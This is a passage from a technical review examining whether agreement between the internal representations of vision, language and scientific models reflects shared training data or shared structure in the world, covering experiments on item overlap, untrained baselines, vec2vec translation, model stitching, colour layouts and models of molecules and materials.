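He and colleagues also tested what the agreement depends on. They fitted a regression to predict one model's vectors from the other's, then measured how well the predictions matched the actual vectors on held-out items from a sample of 1,000 captioned COCO photographs. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not notably lower the score. Removing the background lowered it, and removing the foreground objects lowered it further. Scrambling the words of the captions made it much harder to predict the language model's vectors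 from the vision model's.

These results make it unlikely that the agreement depends on colour or orientation, but they do not show where the models learned about the content of the pictures. If two models associate lighthouses with cliffs, erasing the lighthouse will reduce their agreement whether they learned the association from the same travel blogs or from separate records.

Shang and colleagues address shared data more openly. They tested 25 vision models and 19 language models with a measure based on directions. After reducing each model's vectors to 500 dimensions and evening out the variance in each, they fitted a single rotation that lines up one model's space with the other's. For two items *i* and *j*, with vectors *a* in one model and *b* in the other, they then calculated

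$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

A value of 1 means the direction from one item to the other is the same in both models, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. On photographs and captions from the Flickr30k collection, the average was 0.73 between two language models, 0.45 between two vision models, and 0.31 between a vision model and a language model. For concepts, such as the average of all pictures in an ImageNet category, the corresponding figures were 0.91, 0.73 and 0.49.

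Their appendix gives three reasons why overlapping training data, which they concede, is not the whole explanation.

The researchers say that vision and language models still agree, although direct overlap between images and text is minimal "even when web sources are shared". This answers the objection that the models trained on the same items, but the agreement could still come from shared sources. Another of their results bears more directly on the web-page explanation. CLIP learned from captions found on web pages and the DINO models learned from images alone, yet their agreement with Llama 3 8B was almost the same (0.311 for CLIP and 0.306 for DINO). If exposure to web captions were a major cause, CLIP should have been clearly ahead. The researchers made this comparison to show that CLIP's objective did not cause the agreement, but it also counts against a strong effect of shared captions.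 It covers only one pair of vision models, though, and CLIP did come out ahead on the 2024 study's neighbour score.

The appendix also includes pairs whose training data differ in scale and selection, though its table of unequal pairs has only three rows. A large CLIP model and a smaller MAE model trained on ImageNet scored 0.376, below the average of 0.45 for vision models. The gap could come from the difference in data, but it could equally come from the difference in size or objective, since MAE models generally scored lower than CLIP and DINO models. The pair does show that some agreement remains despite a large difference in training data. But ImageNet's makers found their photographs through web search engines, so the two datasets still reflect the same habits of photographing and publishing.

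The remaining reason is that untrained networks scored near zero, which rules out architecture alone as the cause. This result does not distinguish shared data from shared reality, because neither can affect a network before it is trained.

Shang and colleagues report elsewhere that the choice of dataset had little effect on vision models with the same objective. This may not answer the objection, because changing the dataset can reveal an effect of shared data only if it also changes how much data the models share. Shang and colleagues note in their appendix that the image–text collections behind CLIP and similar models overlap substantially, so replacing one with another may leave most of the shared data in place.

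MAE models are especially useful for judging source overlap because they learned from a relatively small set of photographs without labels or captions. In the 2024 comparison they agreed surprisingly little with other models, which might suggest that models need more web data in common to agree. Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation. For each model they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a short list of active features. An image might then have features for "striped" and "four-legged" instead of thousands of numbers that mix such properties together. When the researchers compared these lists, the MAE models' disadvantage in neighbour overlap largely disappeared.

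This suggests that MAE models contain much of the shared information in a form that the usual score detects poorly. Each autoencoder was trained on vectors from only one model, so it could not copy structure from the other. The improvement was mostly in small neighbourhoods, and overlap fell when the researchers compared 100 neighbours among 1,000 items. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the low MAE scores to a lack of shared web pages.

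### Frequent words and associated words

Bangachev and colleagues also examined how agreement depends on how much evidence a model has about an item. They ranked common English words by frequency and compared language models with text-embedding models on successive groups of 500 words. Agreement was higher for frequent words and fell roughly in line with the increase in 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency. The error of an average follows the same formula, with sample size in place of *f*. The trend persisted when they used only nouns or only words that every model processes as a single token.

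Their explanation is that each model learns a common signal plus some noise, and that more examples reduce the noise. A small calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what this implies about shared data. Let *S* be the variance of the common signal, *N*/*f* the variance of each model's error, and ρ the correlation between the two models' errors. The correlation between the models is then

$$\frac{S + \rho N/f}{S + N/f}$$

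If *S* = 1 and a rare word has *N*/*f* = 1, two models with independent errors correlate at 0.5. If their errors correlate at 0.8 because they were trained on many of the same sentences, the models correlate at 0.9. For a frequent word with *N*/*f* = 0.01, the models correlate at 0.99 or more in both cases. Correlated errors therefore reduce the loss of agreement on rare words.

The observed fall therefore suggests that the models do not simply repeat chance features of the same documents. Bangachev and colleagues use similar reasoning to exclude pairs from the same model family in some comparisons, because models trained on similar data have highly correlated errors. But the common signal in the formula can be anything that both models estimate. If all English web text exaggerates how often lottery tickets win, more text will bring both models closer to that exaggeration. The experiment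 also covers only text models, and uses a general list of word frequencies instead of counts from the models' training data.

A second study, Cárdenas Piepereit's *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), tested whether four language models group words by association or by meaning. It used 12 pairs of associated words and 12 pairs of synonyms. "Coffee" and "cup" would be an associated pair, for instance, and "sofa" and "couch" would be synonyms. The study checked whether the words in a pair lay closer together within a model than chance would predict.

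Associated words lay closer together at all five tested layers in Qwen2 and Mistral, but only at the first and last layers in FLAN-T5. In Phi-3, the result narrowly missed statistical significance at most layers. Mistral was the only model in which synonyms lay closer together at every layer. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, for most of the models, the pattern fits word co-occurrence in the training text better than a deeper convergence on meaning.

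This is weak evidence for the shared-data objection. Coffee and cups occur together in kitchens as well as in sentences, so a model that had learned about the world would also associate them. The study has only 12 pairs of each kind, and a significant result for one kind but not the other does not show that the two kinds differ. Its sole author discloses that AI agents ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text. The finding justifies repeating the test with hundreds of word pairs and more models.

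### What untrained networks share

Three of the studies compared trained networks with untrained ones, with conflicting results.

| Study | Models compared | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Convergence Without Understanding* | 14 language models | CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| *Convergence Without Understanding* | 14 language models | Neighbour overlap | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 | CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
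| Cárdenas Piepereit | Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 | Neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Shang and colleagues | 44 vision and language models | Matching directions | 0.31–0.73 | Near zero |

*Convergence Without Understanding* used 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. It argues that much of the similarity between models comes from the transformer architecture. If so, a high CKA between two trained models need not reflect their data.

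Another possible source is the test text itself. An untrained language model assigns a random vector to each token and then mixes the vectors of a text. Two texts with many tokens in common will usually have similar vectors, whatever the random numbers are. Two untrained models can then agree because, in both, the similarity between texts depends on how many words they share. The 800 problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, which would strengthen this effect. Neither of the two studies that found high CKA in untrained models tested this explanation.

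Architecture and test items alone are less likely to produce agreement between an image model and a text model than between two image models. An untrained vision model may group pictures by brightness or colour, but pictures of similar brightness do not generally have captions with similar wording.

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports CKA for trained models ranging from zero at the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors, to 0.944 in the middle layers, so whether training raises or lowers CKA may depend on the layer measured. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the near-zero CKA of the trained pair to a few extremely large values in the vectors, which dominate CKA but affect neighbour rankings less. That can explain the reversal between the two measures in that study, but not why untrained models had higher neighbour overlap than trained ones in the larger study and lower overlap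 in the smaller. The smaller study could run its baseline on only one pair of models, and one of them, FLAN-T5, differs from ordinary language models in architecture and training objective.

Untrained baselines also cannot measure how architecture and data interact. Two transformers might pick up the same regularity from shared text because their architecture makes it easy to learn. Neither untrained transformers nor two trained models with different architectures would show that effect.

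### Translation without matching examples

All these measures require the researcher to know which items correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors of one text-embedding model into those of another without a single text that both have processed. It starts with one collection of vectors from each model, computed from different texts, and trains a translator under three conditions:

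1. Translated vectors must be indistinguishable from the target model's own vectors to a second network that tries to tell them apart.
2. A vector translated to the other model and back must return close to where it started.
3. The distances between vectors must stay roughly the same after translation.

None of these conditions specifies which vectors belong together, so the translator can find the right match only if the two collections have a similar overall shape. For the best pairs of models, translated vectors reached a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the target model's actual vectors for the same text, where 1 means the directions are identical. This is stronger evidence of agreement than a neighbour score above chance, and the paper presents it as support for a strong form of the platonic representation hypothesis.

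The models came from different developers and differed in architecture, size and training data. But they were mostly text models, and different training sets for text models can still have much in common. Several started from networks pretrained on Wikipedia or crawled web pages, and were then trained further on the same public collections of questions and answers. The translator learned from questions and passages drawn from Wikipedia. It also worked on tweets and medical records, which shows that it can handle new kinds of text, but the models' shared training sources could still explain why translation works. Translation was less accurate with CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text.

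Models trained on different languages offer a somewhat stricter comparison. Huh and colleagues cite work by Moschella and colleagues in which an encoder trained on English worked with a decoder trained on French, although nobody had trained the two together. Word-for-word repetition cannot explain the match, because the training sentences were in different languages. But English and French writers review the same films and report the same elections, and many web pages exist in both languages.

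Researchers could also use vec2vec to measure the effect of source overlap by comparing its accuracy between two embedding models trained on the same archive with its accuracy between two otherwise similar models trained on unrelated archives.

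## Training experiments that control how much two models share

Researchers who train both models from scratch can control what the models share, instead of reconstructing it from developers' records. Li and colleagues at Duke University trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and varied either the training items or the task. They released the first version of the study in May 2025, and Vu, Li and colleagues revised it for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*.

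The 2026 revision covers more kinds of model, including large language models and diffusion models (which produce images by removing noise in steps), and its wording is more cautious. In 2025 the team concluded that overlap in data and overlap in task both "drive" similarity. In the 2026 abstract, they describe both as positively associated with similarity in many settings, with clear evidence for models that classify images or text and weaker trends for models that generate text. The detailed figures given here come from the 2025 version.

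### A chosen fraction of common items

Li and colleagues split each dataset so that a fraction α of each model's training items also goes to the other model. One dataset was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. If each model gets 200 photographs of tractors and α is 0.3, both train on the same 60, and each gets another 140 that the other does not. The same rule applies to every category, and the training sets stay the same size whatever the value of α. For text, the researchers cut a corpus into 80 equal blocks and distributed them at random.

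The researchers used three kinds of network: ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier; a variational autoencoder, which is trained to compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it; and NanoGPT, a small language model. They trained ten pairs of networks for each image dataset and six for each text dataset, using different random seeds. They measured each pair's CKA on new items from the same collection and on unfamiliar material, such as handwritten digits for the image networks.

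They summarised the results with straight lines. For CIFAR-100, the line is

$$\text{CKA} = 0.45 + 0.12\,\alpha$$

The table gives each line's values at both ends and its R², the share of the variation in CKA that the line accounts for.

| Network and training data | Test data | CKA, no common items | CKA, all items common | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
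| | Handwritten digits | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| | House numbers | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| | Handwritten digits | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| | House numbers | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| NanoGPT, Shakespeare | Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| | Children's stories | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
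| | Wikipedia text | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories, similarity rose steadily as the models shared more photographs. But networks trained on entirely separate photographs still reached 79% of the CKA of networks trained on identical photographs on CIFAR-100, and 80% on TinyImageNet. The language models trained on separate Shakespeare text reached 92% of the CKA of those trained on identical text.

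Networks trained on identical photographs reached a CKA of only about 0.6. Their differences could come only from chance in training, such as random starting weights. If CKA behaved like a share of variance, which it does only roughly, the CIFAR-100 results would attribute 0.45 to what any sample of the collection teaches, 0.12 to the particular photographs, and 0.43 to chance in training. Chance would then matter more than whether two models saw the same items.

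CKA tends to be higher for wide networks, which is one reason the EPFL researchers calibrated it. This bias can't explain the slopes, because both networks in every pair have the same width at all values of α. It probably explains little of the constants either, since a version of CKA corrected for it gave nearly the same values.

### Weaker trends and scores with no room to rise

On unfamiliar images, the number of training photographs two networks shared predicted their similarity poorly. For TinyImageNet networks tested on handwritten digits, overlap accounted for only 6% of the variation in similarity between pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that networks represent familiar material more consistently, which may explain why overlap was a poor predictor. It does not explain why both sets of classifiers had a higher average CKA on digits than on the kind of photograph they were trained on.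 Digits vary in fewer ways than photographs do, and CKA gives most weight to the main directions of variation, so two networks may more easily score as similar on digits.

The autoencoders' CKA was between 0.98 and 1.00 on all three sets of test images, whether or not they had trained on the same pictures, so they had almost no room to become more similar. The team attributes these high scores to the network's small capacity, which limited what it could learn. NanoGPT models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, scored almost as high, about 0.97 at every degree of overlap. Because all these scores were already near the maximum, the lack of change doesn't show that shared training data is irrelevant.

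On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the similarity between classifiers depended heavily on the measure. Pairs of classifiers had a CKA above 0.9 but a mutual nearest-neighbour score below about 0.12. The networks labelled 92% of the images correctly, so they mostly agreed on each image's category, but training on the labels did not require them to arrange the images within a category in the same way. The gap between broad and fine agreement in large galleries is similar, although the CIFAR-10 models both process images and train on the same categories.

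For the language models trained on TinyStories, the order was reversed. They shared about 62% of their neighbours on new stories but about 92% on passages of Shakespeare, which were not in their training data. They can't have learned much about Shakespeare from children's stories, so their agreement there may come from the test passages themselves. Two networks that have learned little can still place passages that share many words close together. Testing an untrained pair would have shown how much of the score comes from this, but the 2025 version has no such baseline. In the comparison of 14 other language models described earlier, untrained networks reached a CKA of 0.864, which is higher than the 0.80 of the Shakespeare pairs with no common items. The models and test texts were different, so the two values can't be subtracted, but the comparison makes it unsafe to credit the whole 0.80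 to training.

### The same images with different labels

Both halves of CIFAR-100 have the same 100 labels, so networks trained on different halves share no photographs but still learn the same task. To separate the effect of shared images from that of a shared task, Li and colleagues built ColorShapeDigit800K, a set of artificial images that each show a geometric shape and a digit in some colour. Both networks train on the same images but with different labels. For a picture of a red triangle and an eight, one network might learn to answer "triangle" and the other "eight".

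| What the two networks must name | Categories | Fitted CKA |
|---|---|---|
| One the shape, the other the digit | 8 and 10 | 0.01 |
| Two attributes each, one of them common to both | 80 and 80, or 80 and 100 | 0.33 |
| Both the shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 | 0.65 |

Two networks can thus end up with almost no similarity even when they train on exactly the same images. Both learned their tasks, with an average accuracy of at least 98.5% at every stage. But each network can discard the feature it doesn't have to name, the digit in one case and the shape in the other, so the information they keep can be unrelated.

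This result also provides a makeshift baseline for the image classifiers. The networks in these pairs had the same architecture, training images and test images, yet their CKA was close to zero. Sharing an architecture and test images therefore does not guarantee a high score in trained ResNets, and the common categories probably account for much of the 0.45 on CIFAR-100. The baseline is less clear-cut on other images. On house numbers, networks that had learned different labels still had a fitted CKA of 0.21, compared with 0.61 for those that had learned the same labels.

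As the labels include more attributes, the two tasks overlap more, but each network also has to retain more of every image. Training both networks to name only the shape would separate these effects, because their tasks would be identical but simple. If such a pair reached 0.65, overlap would be enough to explain the rise, while a much lower score would mean that the number of attributes also matters.

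The near-zero score is also an extreme case. In these artificial images, a triangle can appear with any digit, as the 800 combined categories imply. On the web, different tasks usually draw on related facts. Detecting worktops and taps, for example, will help both a network learning to recognise kitchens and one learning to recognise kettles. Training on the same web data could therefore produce more agreement between networks with different objectives than this experiment found.

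The result supports the platonic representation hypothesis's argument from many tasks, that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations suit them all. It is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the shared-data objection, that common training data is enough to make models agree. But it also limits the hypothesis, because two highly accurate networks represented the same world in unrelated ways.

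### Common categories and common corpora

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied how many whole categories two image classifiers shared. Classifiers that shared more categories also shared more photographs, so the experiment changed the task and the data together.

Sharing categories raised similarity on unfamiliar images more than sharing photographs alone did. For the CIFAR-100 networks, CKA on handwritten digits rose from 0.41 with no shared categories to 0.70 with identical ones, and CKA on house numbers rose from 0.39 to 0.63. But on photographs from the categories that both networks had learned, CKA fell from 0.76 to 0.65, and for TinyImageNet it hardly changed.

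The team explains the fall with t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a flat map. The maps covered a larger area when the networks shared more categories, and the team interprets this as a larger difference between the two networks' representations. This is not convincing, because CKA ignores overall scale and distances on a t-SNE map have no fixed unit. A simpler explanation is that the test set changed. It included only categories that both networks had learned, so a small overlap left few categories to test. Networks can separate a few categories cleanly, as the CIFAR-10 pairs did with their CKA above 0.9, but a larger overlap made the test harder.

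The researchers trained each language model on up to three corpora, drawn from sources as different as Shakespeare, computer code, textbooks and Wikipedia. The fitted CKA between two models, measured on text from corpora that neither had trained on, rose from 0.58 when they shared no corpora to 1.00 when they shared all of them. This is the steepest fitted line for any of the language models, which suggests that for text, the choice of corpus matters more than whether two models train on the same passages from one corpus.

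The value of 1.00 needs some caution because separately trained networks rarely match so closely, and the Shakespeare pairs reached only 0.87 after training on identical text. Both models in a pair may have started from the same random weights. If so, identical corpora would produce nearly identical models, and the line would exaggerate the effect of overlap. The value of 0.58 also doesn't measure what fully separate sources would yield, because all the corpora are mainly in English or code, and language models that had learned from the web wrote the stories in TinyStories.

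To compare these influences, Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the similarity score. The mutual information was 0.360 for shared items, 0.566 for shared tasks with the same images, and 0.747 when both varied together. They concluded that the combination has the strongest effect.

This ranking is weaker than it looks. Mutual information measures how predictable the score is, so a small but regular rise can count for more than a large, noisy one. It also ignores direction, so the fall on CIFAR-100 adds to the combination's mutual information just as a rise would. The figure for tasks comes only from ResNets on artificial images, whereas the figure for items averages over several kinds of network, including the autoencoders that had no room to change. The 2026 abstract no longer includes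 the claim that the combination is strongest.

Vu and colleagues tested whether the similarity scores matter for behaviour, using pictures altered slightly to make an image classifier give the wrong label. Pictures that fooled one network fooled a second more often when the two networks' representations were more similar. This is an association, but it makes it less likely that the scores reflect only a quirk of how similarity is measured.

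### Common items and a common source

Even at α = 0, the two halves of CIFAR-100 come from one collection. Its makers gathered the photographs by searching the web for the names of things, and the Duke researchers divided them at random. If web photographs of tractors usually show green machines in sunny fields, so will the tractor photographs in both halves. Two networks can learn this pattern from entirely different photographs, and their resulting agreement will contribute to the 0.45, not to the slope.

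The split therefore measures the effect of item overlap while leaving source overlap and shared selection in place. The constant combines the effects of everything else the networks share: the categories, the people who took and published the photographs, the architecture and the way tractors really look. We can't tell from this design whether most of the constant comes from the common collection, as a critic could argue, or from the way tractors really look, as a defender could argue.

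Item overlap may matter even less for models trained on web-scale data. As two random samples from one source grow, the peculiarities of individual items average out and the samples resemble each other more, so it makes less difference whether they share items. The habits of the people who supply the source should still have an influence, because they shape both samples at any size. This extrapolates from sampling theory, and similarity between models need not grow smoothly with the amount of data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found that this similarity dips near the point where networks memorise their training data perfectly.

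The findings apply most directly to pairs such as LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, which learned from many of the same documents. They suggest that removing the shared documents would lower such a pair's agreement only a little. An image-only model and a text-only model have no training items in common, so the slope in the Duke experiment has no direct counterpart for them, and only the unresolved constant is relevant. All the networks were small, and Li and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about production-scale models. They also compared only networks of the same architecture, so their results don't show whether shared data would make networks of different designs agree.

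### A small world with known facts

Training on data from an artificial world avoids web data altogether. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* defines such a world by the coordinates of 5,075 cities and uses seven geometric tasks to turn them into training data for models that predict the next symbol in a sequence. A task could, for example, require the distance between two cities. Because the experimenters know every coordinate, they know what there is to learn about this world.

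Models trained on different single tasks arranged the cities in clearly different ways. When each model learned several tasks, the arrangements became more alike, even between two models with no task in common. The study presents this as controlled evidence for the argument from many tasks.

The result counts against the idea that agreement requires shared training examples, since models with different tasks train on different sequences. It also rules out the web's publishing habits as a cause, because nobody chose which distances between cities were interesting enough to write about. The models still share the set of cities, their coordinates and the experimenters' notation. The coordinates are the "reality" of this small world, so a shared world seems able to produce agreement here without shared documents.

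But the single-task models also drew on the same coordinates, and their representations differed. As in the experiment with shapes and digits, a common world led to a common representation only when the training was demanding enough. After training models on all seven tasks, the researchers trained them further to add new cities. Tasks they call divergent made it harder for the models to fit the new cities into the existing arrangement. Even models trained on all seven tasks can therefore store new facts about the same world inconsistently.

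The experiment shows that shared structure can produce agreement, but it doesn't show that this happens in models trained on web data. Its models also all receive the same kind of input, whereas an image model and a language model have to reach the same arrangement from data that differ in form and often in content.

### How much information two modalities have in common

*Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) examines that difference in content. It distinguishes redundant information, which both modalities carry, from unique information, which only one carries. A photograph of a lighthouse and the caption "a white lighthouse on a cliff" are largely redundant. If the caption were "where my parents met", most of its information would be unique to the text. The study also considers heterogeneity, or how dissimilar the two kinds of data are.

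When both modalities carried exactly the same information, the results supported the platonic representation hypothesis. Alignment was weaker when the modalities were more heterogeneous and each carried more information that the other lacked. In datasets with much of this unique information, alignment often did not rise with performance. The 2024 finding that stronger models agreed more may therefore depend on test pairs in which the caption repeats much of what the picture shows.

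Agreement that rises with redundancy fits the concession by Huh and colleagues that models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. It is compatible with both convergence on reality and convergence on shared web data, because varying redundancy is different from varying source overlap. A photograph and a paragraph from one travel blog may have little information in common if the paragraph describes something the photograph doesn't show. A satellite image and a farmer's diary come from separate sources, yet both can record when a field was harvested.

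The way web data is filtered could also raise agreement. LAION kept pairs whose alt text matched the image well, which removed many pairs with information found in only the image or only the text. The open versions of CLIP trained on LAION therefore learned from an unusually redundant part of the web. This could explain some of their agreement with language models, even if no page had contributed to both training sets.

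### Applying the same controls to pictures and text

The Duke method could be adapted to an image model and a language model by varying the fraction of scenes used to train both. Balestriero and LeCun's small Flickr experiment is a starting point, because its image and text encoders learned from the same scenes. A follow-up could keep the text encoder's captions for half of the photographs and replace the rest with captions of other photographs from the same collection. A final version would have no scenes in common.

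If the score hardly fell, shared scenes would explain little of the agreement, much as shared photographs explained little of the agreement within a single modality. But the photographs and captions would still come from the same collection. Replacing the captions with equally detailed ones on the same subjects from an unrelated archive would test how much the shared source contributes.

An experimenter could delete captions and other descriptions of how things look from an ordinary text corpus, then retrain the language model. This would test whether its agreement with an image model depends on people having described what they see. Because the deletion also removes knowledge about the world, a fair comparison needs a second language model whose corpus has lost the same amount of non-visual text. If the agreement survived the loss of visual descriptions, the language model would have to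 infer that horses and zebras look alike from other facts, such as what they eat and how they run. This result would rule out captions as the main cause of the agreement, but not the remaining sentences on the same web pages.

A fall in agreement would be harder to interpret, because any description of a zebra might supply the missing information, even one from a page without a picture. The experimenter would have to replace the removed descriptions with ones from a separate source, such as people's notes on photographs that had never been online. If agreement recovered fully, it would have depended on the language model having visual information, but not on the web's particular version of it.

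Balestriero and LeCun's work with an image captioner suggests that text carrying information from pictures can raise agreement considerably. But their encoder learned only from texts about images, whereas an ordinary language model can also learn what things are like from many other sentences.

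## Tests on models whose training data come from separate sources

No experiment so far has removed the web as the common source of pictures and text. A few comparisons come closer because their models learned from different photograph collections, simulated molecules or telescope data. But the less the data have to do with the web, the less they resemble the captioned pictures that Huh and colleagues used to compare vision and language models.

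### Networks joined across two photograph collections

In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi tested whether the later layers of one image network could work with the output of another network's early layers. Researchers now call this model stitching. An input *x* passes through the first *k* layers of a network *f*, then through a new layer *h*, then through the remaining layers of a network *g*:

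$$F(x) = g_m(\cdots g_{k+1}(h(f_k(\cdots f_1(x)))))$$

The layer *h* is learned, but it can only rotate, stretch and shift the vectors. If the joined network *F* still classifies images well, layer *k* of *f* must contain the information that *g* needs, in nearly the right form.

One of their networks was trained on ImageNet, whose labels mostly name objects, and another on Places, whose labels name scenes. According to Huh and colleagues, a network joined from the two still performed well, and early layers were easier to swap than later ones.

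This comparison removes most item overlap but not source overlap, because the makers of both collections found their photographs through web search engines. Shared selection also remains, since people took the photographs in both collections and tend to centre the subject, hold the camera level and shoot in good light whether they are photographing an object or a room.

Selection probably doesn't explain why the early layers match, though. These layers mostly respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in animal visual systems do, and any camera records edges, even one that takes pictures on a timer. But edges are far from what captions describe. Agreement with language depends on the later layers, which represent kinds of things, and these were harder to exchange.

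Stitching is also a lenient test, since two networks can pass it without agreeing on an item's nearest neighbours. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes later studies in which stitching worked between networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in how they were trained. To test the shared-data objection, the useful measure is therefore how much more accuracy is lost when the two networks learned from different photographs than when they learned from the same ones.

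### Colours in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues tested their co-occurrence argument on colours. For images, they used counts instead of a trained network. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours that lay within four pixels of one another in the CIFAR-10 photographs, counted how often each pair of colours occurred together, and calculated the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI). They treated pairs with a higher PMI as closer together.

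For text, they used RoBERTa, a language model that learned to fill in hidden words, and SimCSE, a version trained further to tell sentences apart. They put each colour word into three short sentences, such as "This color is red", averaged the resulting vectors, and measured the distances between words. The words came from an earlier study in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. Dropping rare names left 20 colours, each represented by the average of the samples given that name.

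To compare the results, they converted each table of distances into a three-dimensional layout, keeping the best of 1,000 fits. They then rotated, shifted, scaled and, where necessary, mirrored each layout to match CIELAB, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. The pixel and word layouts both roughly resembled CIELAB.

The paper shows this resemblance in a picture but gives no score or chance level. Twenty common colours lie far apart, so a layout can look right if it just puts orange between red and yellow and separates dark from pale. The choice of sentences may also make the result look better than it is, since the researchers chose their three templates over an earlier method after finding that the templates worked better. However, they avoided fitting the word vectors directly to CIELAB, which would have made a good match with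 20 colours too easy. A simple check would be to shuffle the colour names before the final alignment and count how often the match looks equally good.

The photographs and the text share no items. Both came at least partly from the web, but source overlap is a poor explanation for this result, because the text on a web page has little influence on which colours are next to each other in its pictures. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to one surface under slightly different light, so similar colours are adjacent in almost any photograph. CIFAR-10's tiny images strengthen the effect, because shrinking a photograph blends adjacent colours. The photographer's choice of subject matters less here than it would for a question like whether cakes and candles appear together.

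Human perception is harder to remove than shared web pages. People who see colours wrote the text, CIELAB is based on human colour judgements, and the camera records red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. A camera built for bees, which see ultraviolet, would produce a different colour layout. The study therefore shows that colour layouts from pixels and from text can match without shared pages, but both layouts reflect colour as humans see it.

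### Molecules, materials and proteins

Models used in chemistry and biology learn mostly from data that nobody selected for its appeal to web readers. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of matter. More than half were interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them from their positions. Others processed molecules written as strings (ethanol is "CCO" in the common SMILES notation), the amino-acid sequences of proteins, or ordinary language. There were fewer than 59 distinct trained models, because the count includes an untrained baseline and lists three general language models three times each, with different inputs.

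Their main measure, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), combines the two scores used so far. It is computed like CKA, but only over pairs of items that both models treat as neighbours:

$$\text{CKNNA}(K,L) = \frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}}, \qquad A(K,L) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

$\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the two models' centred similarity tables. α(*i*, *j*) is 1 if item *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of item *i* in both models, and 0 otherwise. With *k* = 25 and 50,000 structures, a neighbourhood covers 0.05% of the items, compared with about 1% in the 2024 test on Wikipedia captions.

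On QM9, a collection of small organic molecules, string models agreed clearly with interatomic potentials. Edamadaka and colleagues report that the scores exceed the highest found between vision and language models, but the items and neighbourhood sizes differ, so this comparison is weak evidence of which kind of agreement is stronger. Protein models that process sequences agreed with those that process structures almost twice as strongly as the best pairs did for small molecules. The researchers also estimated how many dimensions each model effectively uses and found similar numbers across architectures, about 5 for QM9 and about 10 for more varied materials.

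#### Shared databases

These models did not learn from separate data, however. Of the 34 interatomic potentials listed with a training set, 30 used at least one of three databases of simulated materials: MPTrj, sAlex and OMat24. OMat24's starting structures came largely from Alexandria, the collection from which sAlex was drawn. The training sets of three molecular string models include PubChem, and nearly all the protein models used UniRef50, a database of sequences, or the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures. The models therefore have both item overlap and source overlap, through scientific databases rather than the web.

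Another problem with the strong protein result is that two of the four structure models, ProstT5 and ESM3, are also listed as sequence models, because each learned to handle both kinds of input. As with CLIP, agreement between such a model's structure and sequence representations may come from training on both.

On materials from OMat24, models with the same training set agreed more than models with the same architecture. For example, eSEN and EquiformerV2 are different architectures for interatomic potentials, but an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to an EquiformerV2 model trained on the same data than to an eSEN model trained on MPTrj. On QM9, models with the same training set nearly always contained the same information, while models with different training sets often contained unrelated information. The QM9 result fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which describes models trained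 on different datasets as having "highly similar representations of small molecules".

Shared training data also weakens Edamadaka and colleagues' evidence that better models converge. They found that the more accurately a model predicted energies in OMat24, the more it agreed with UMA Medium, the most accurate model. But UMA Medium was trained on OMat24. Other models trained on OMat24 will tend both to predict those energies well and to agree with UMA Medium, whether or not accuracy itself causes agreement. The trend within a family such as EquiformerV2, whose models differ in size but share a training set, is better evidence for an effect of scale.

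Agreement didn't always mean that the models were right. On structures from OMol25, a set of larger molecules unlike most of the training data, most models made large errors but contained nearly the same incomplete information. Their similarity depended on architecture rather than training set. CKNNA was lower on these molecules than on familiar materials, so the models agreed on the overall layout but not on close neighbours.

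#### Pairs with little data in common

Some pairs of models have much more separate training data. MoLFormer learned from molecular strings in PubChem and ZINC, whereas most versions of Orb, an interatomic potential, learned only from simulated inorganic materials. They have no training items in common and almost certainly no common source. Web users did not select the data for either model, although chemists chose which substances to catalogue or simulate. Agreement between MoLFormer and Orb is therefore good evidence that models can agree without sharing training items or web pages.

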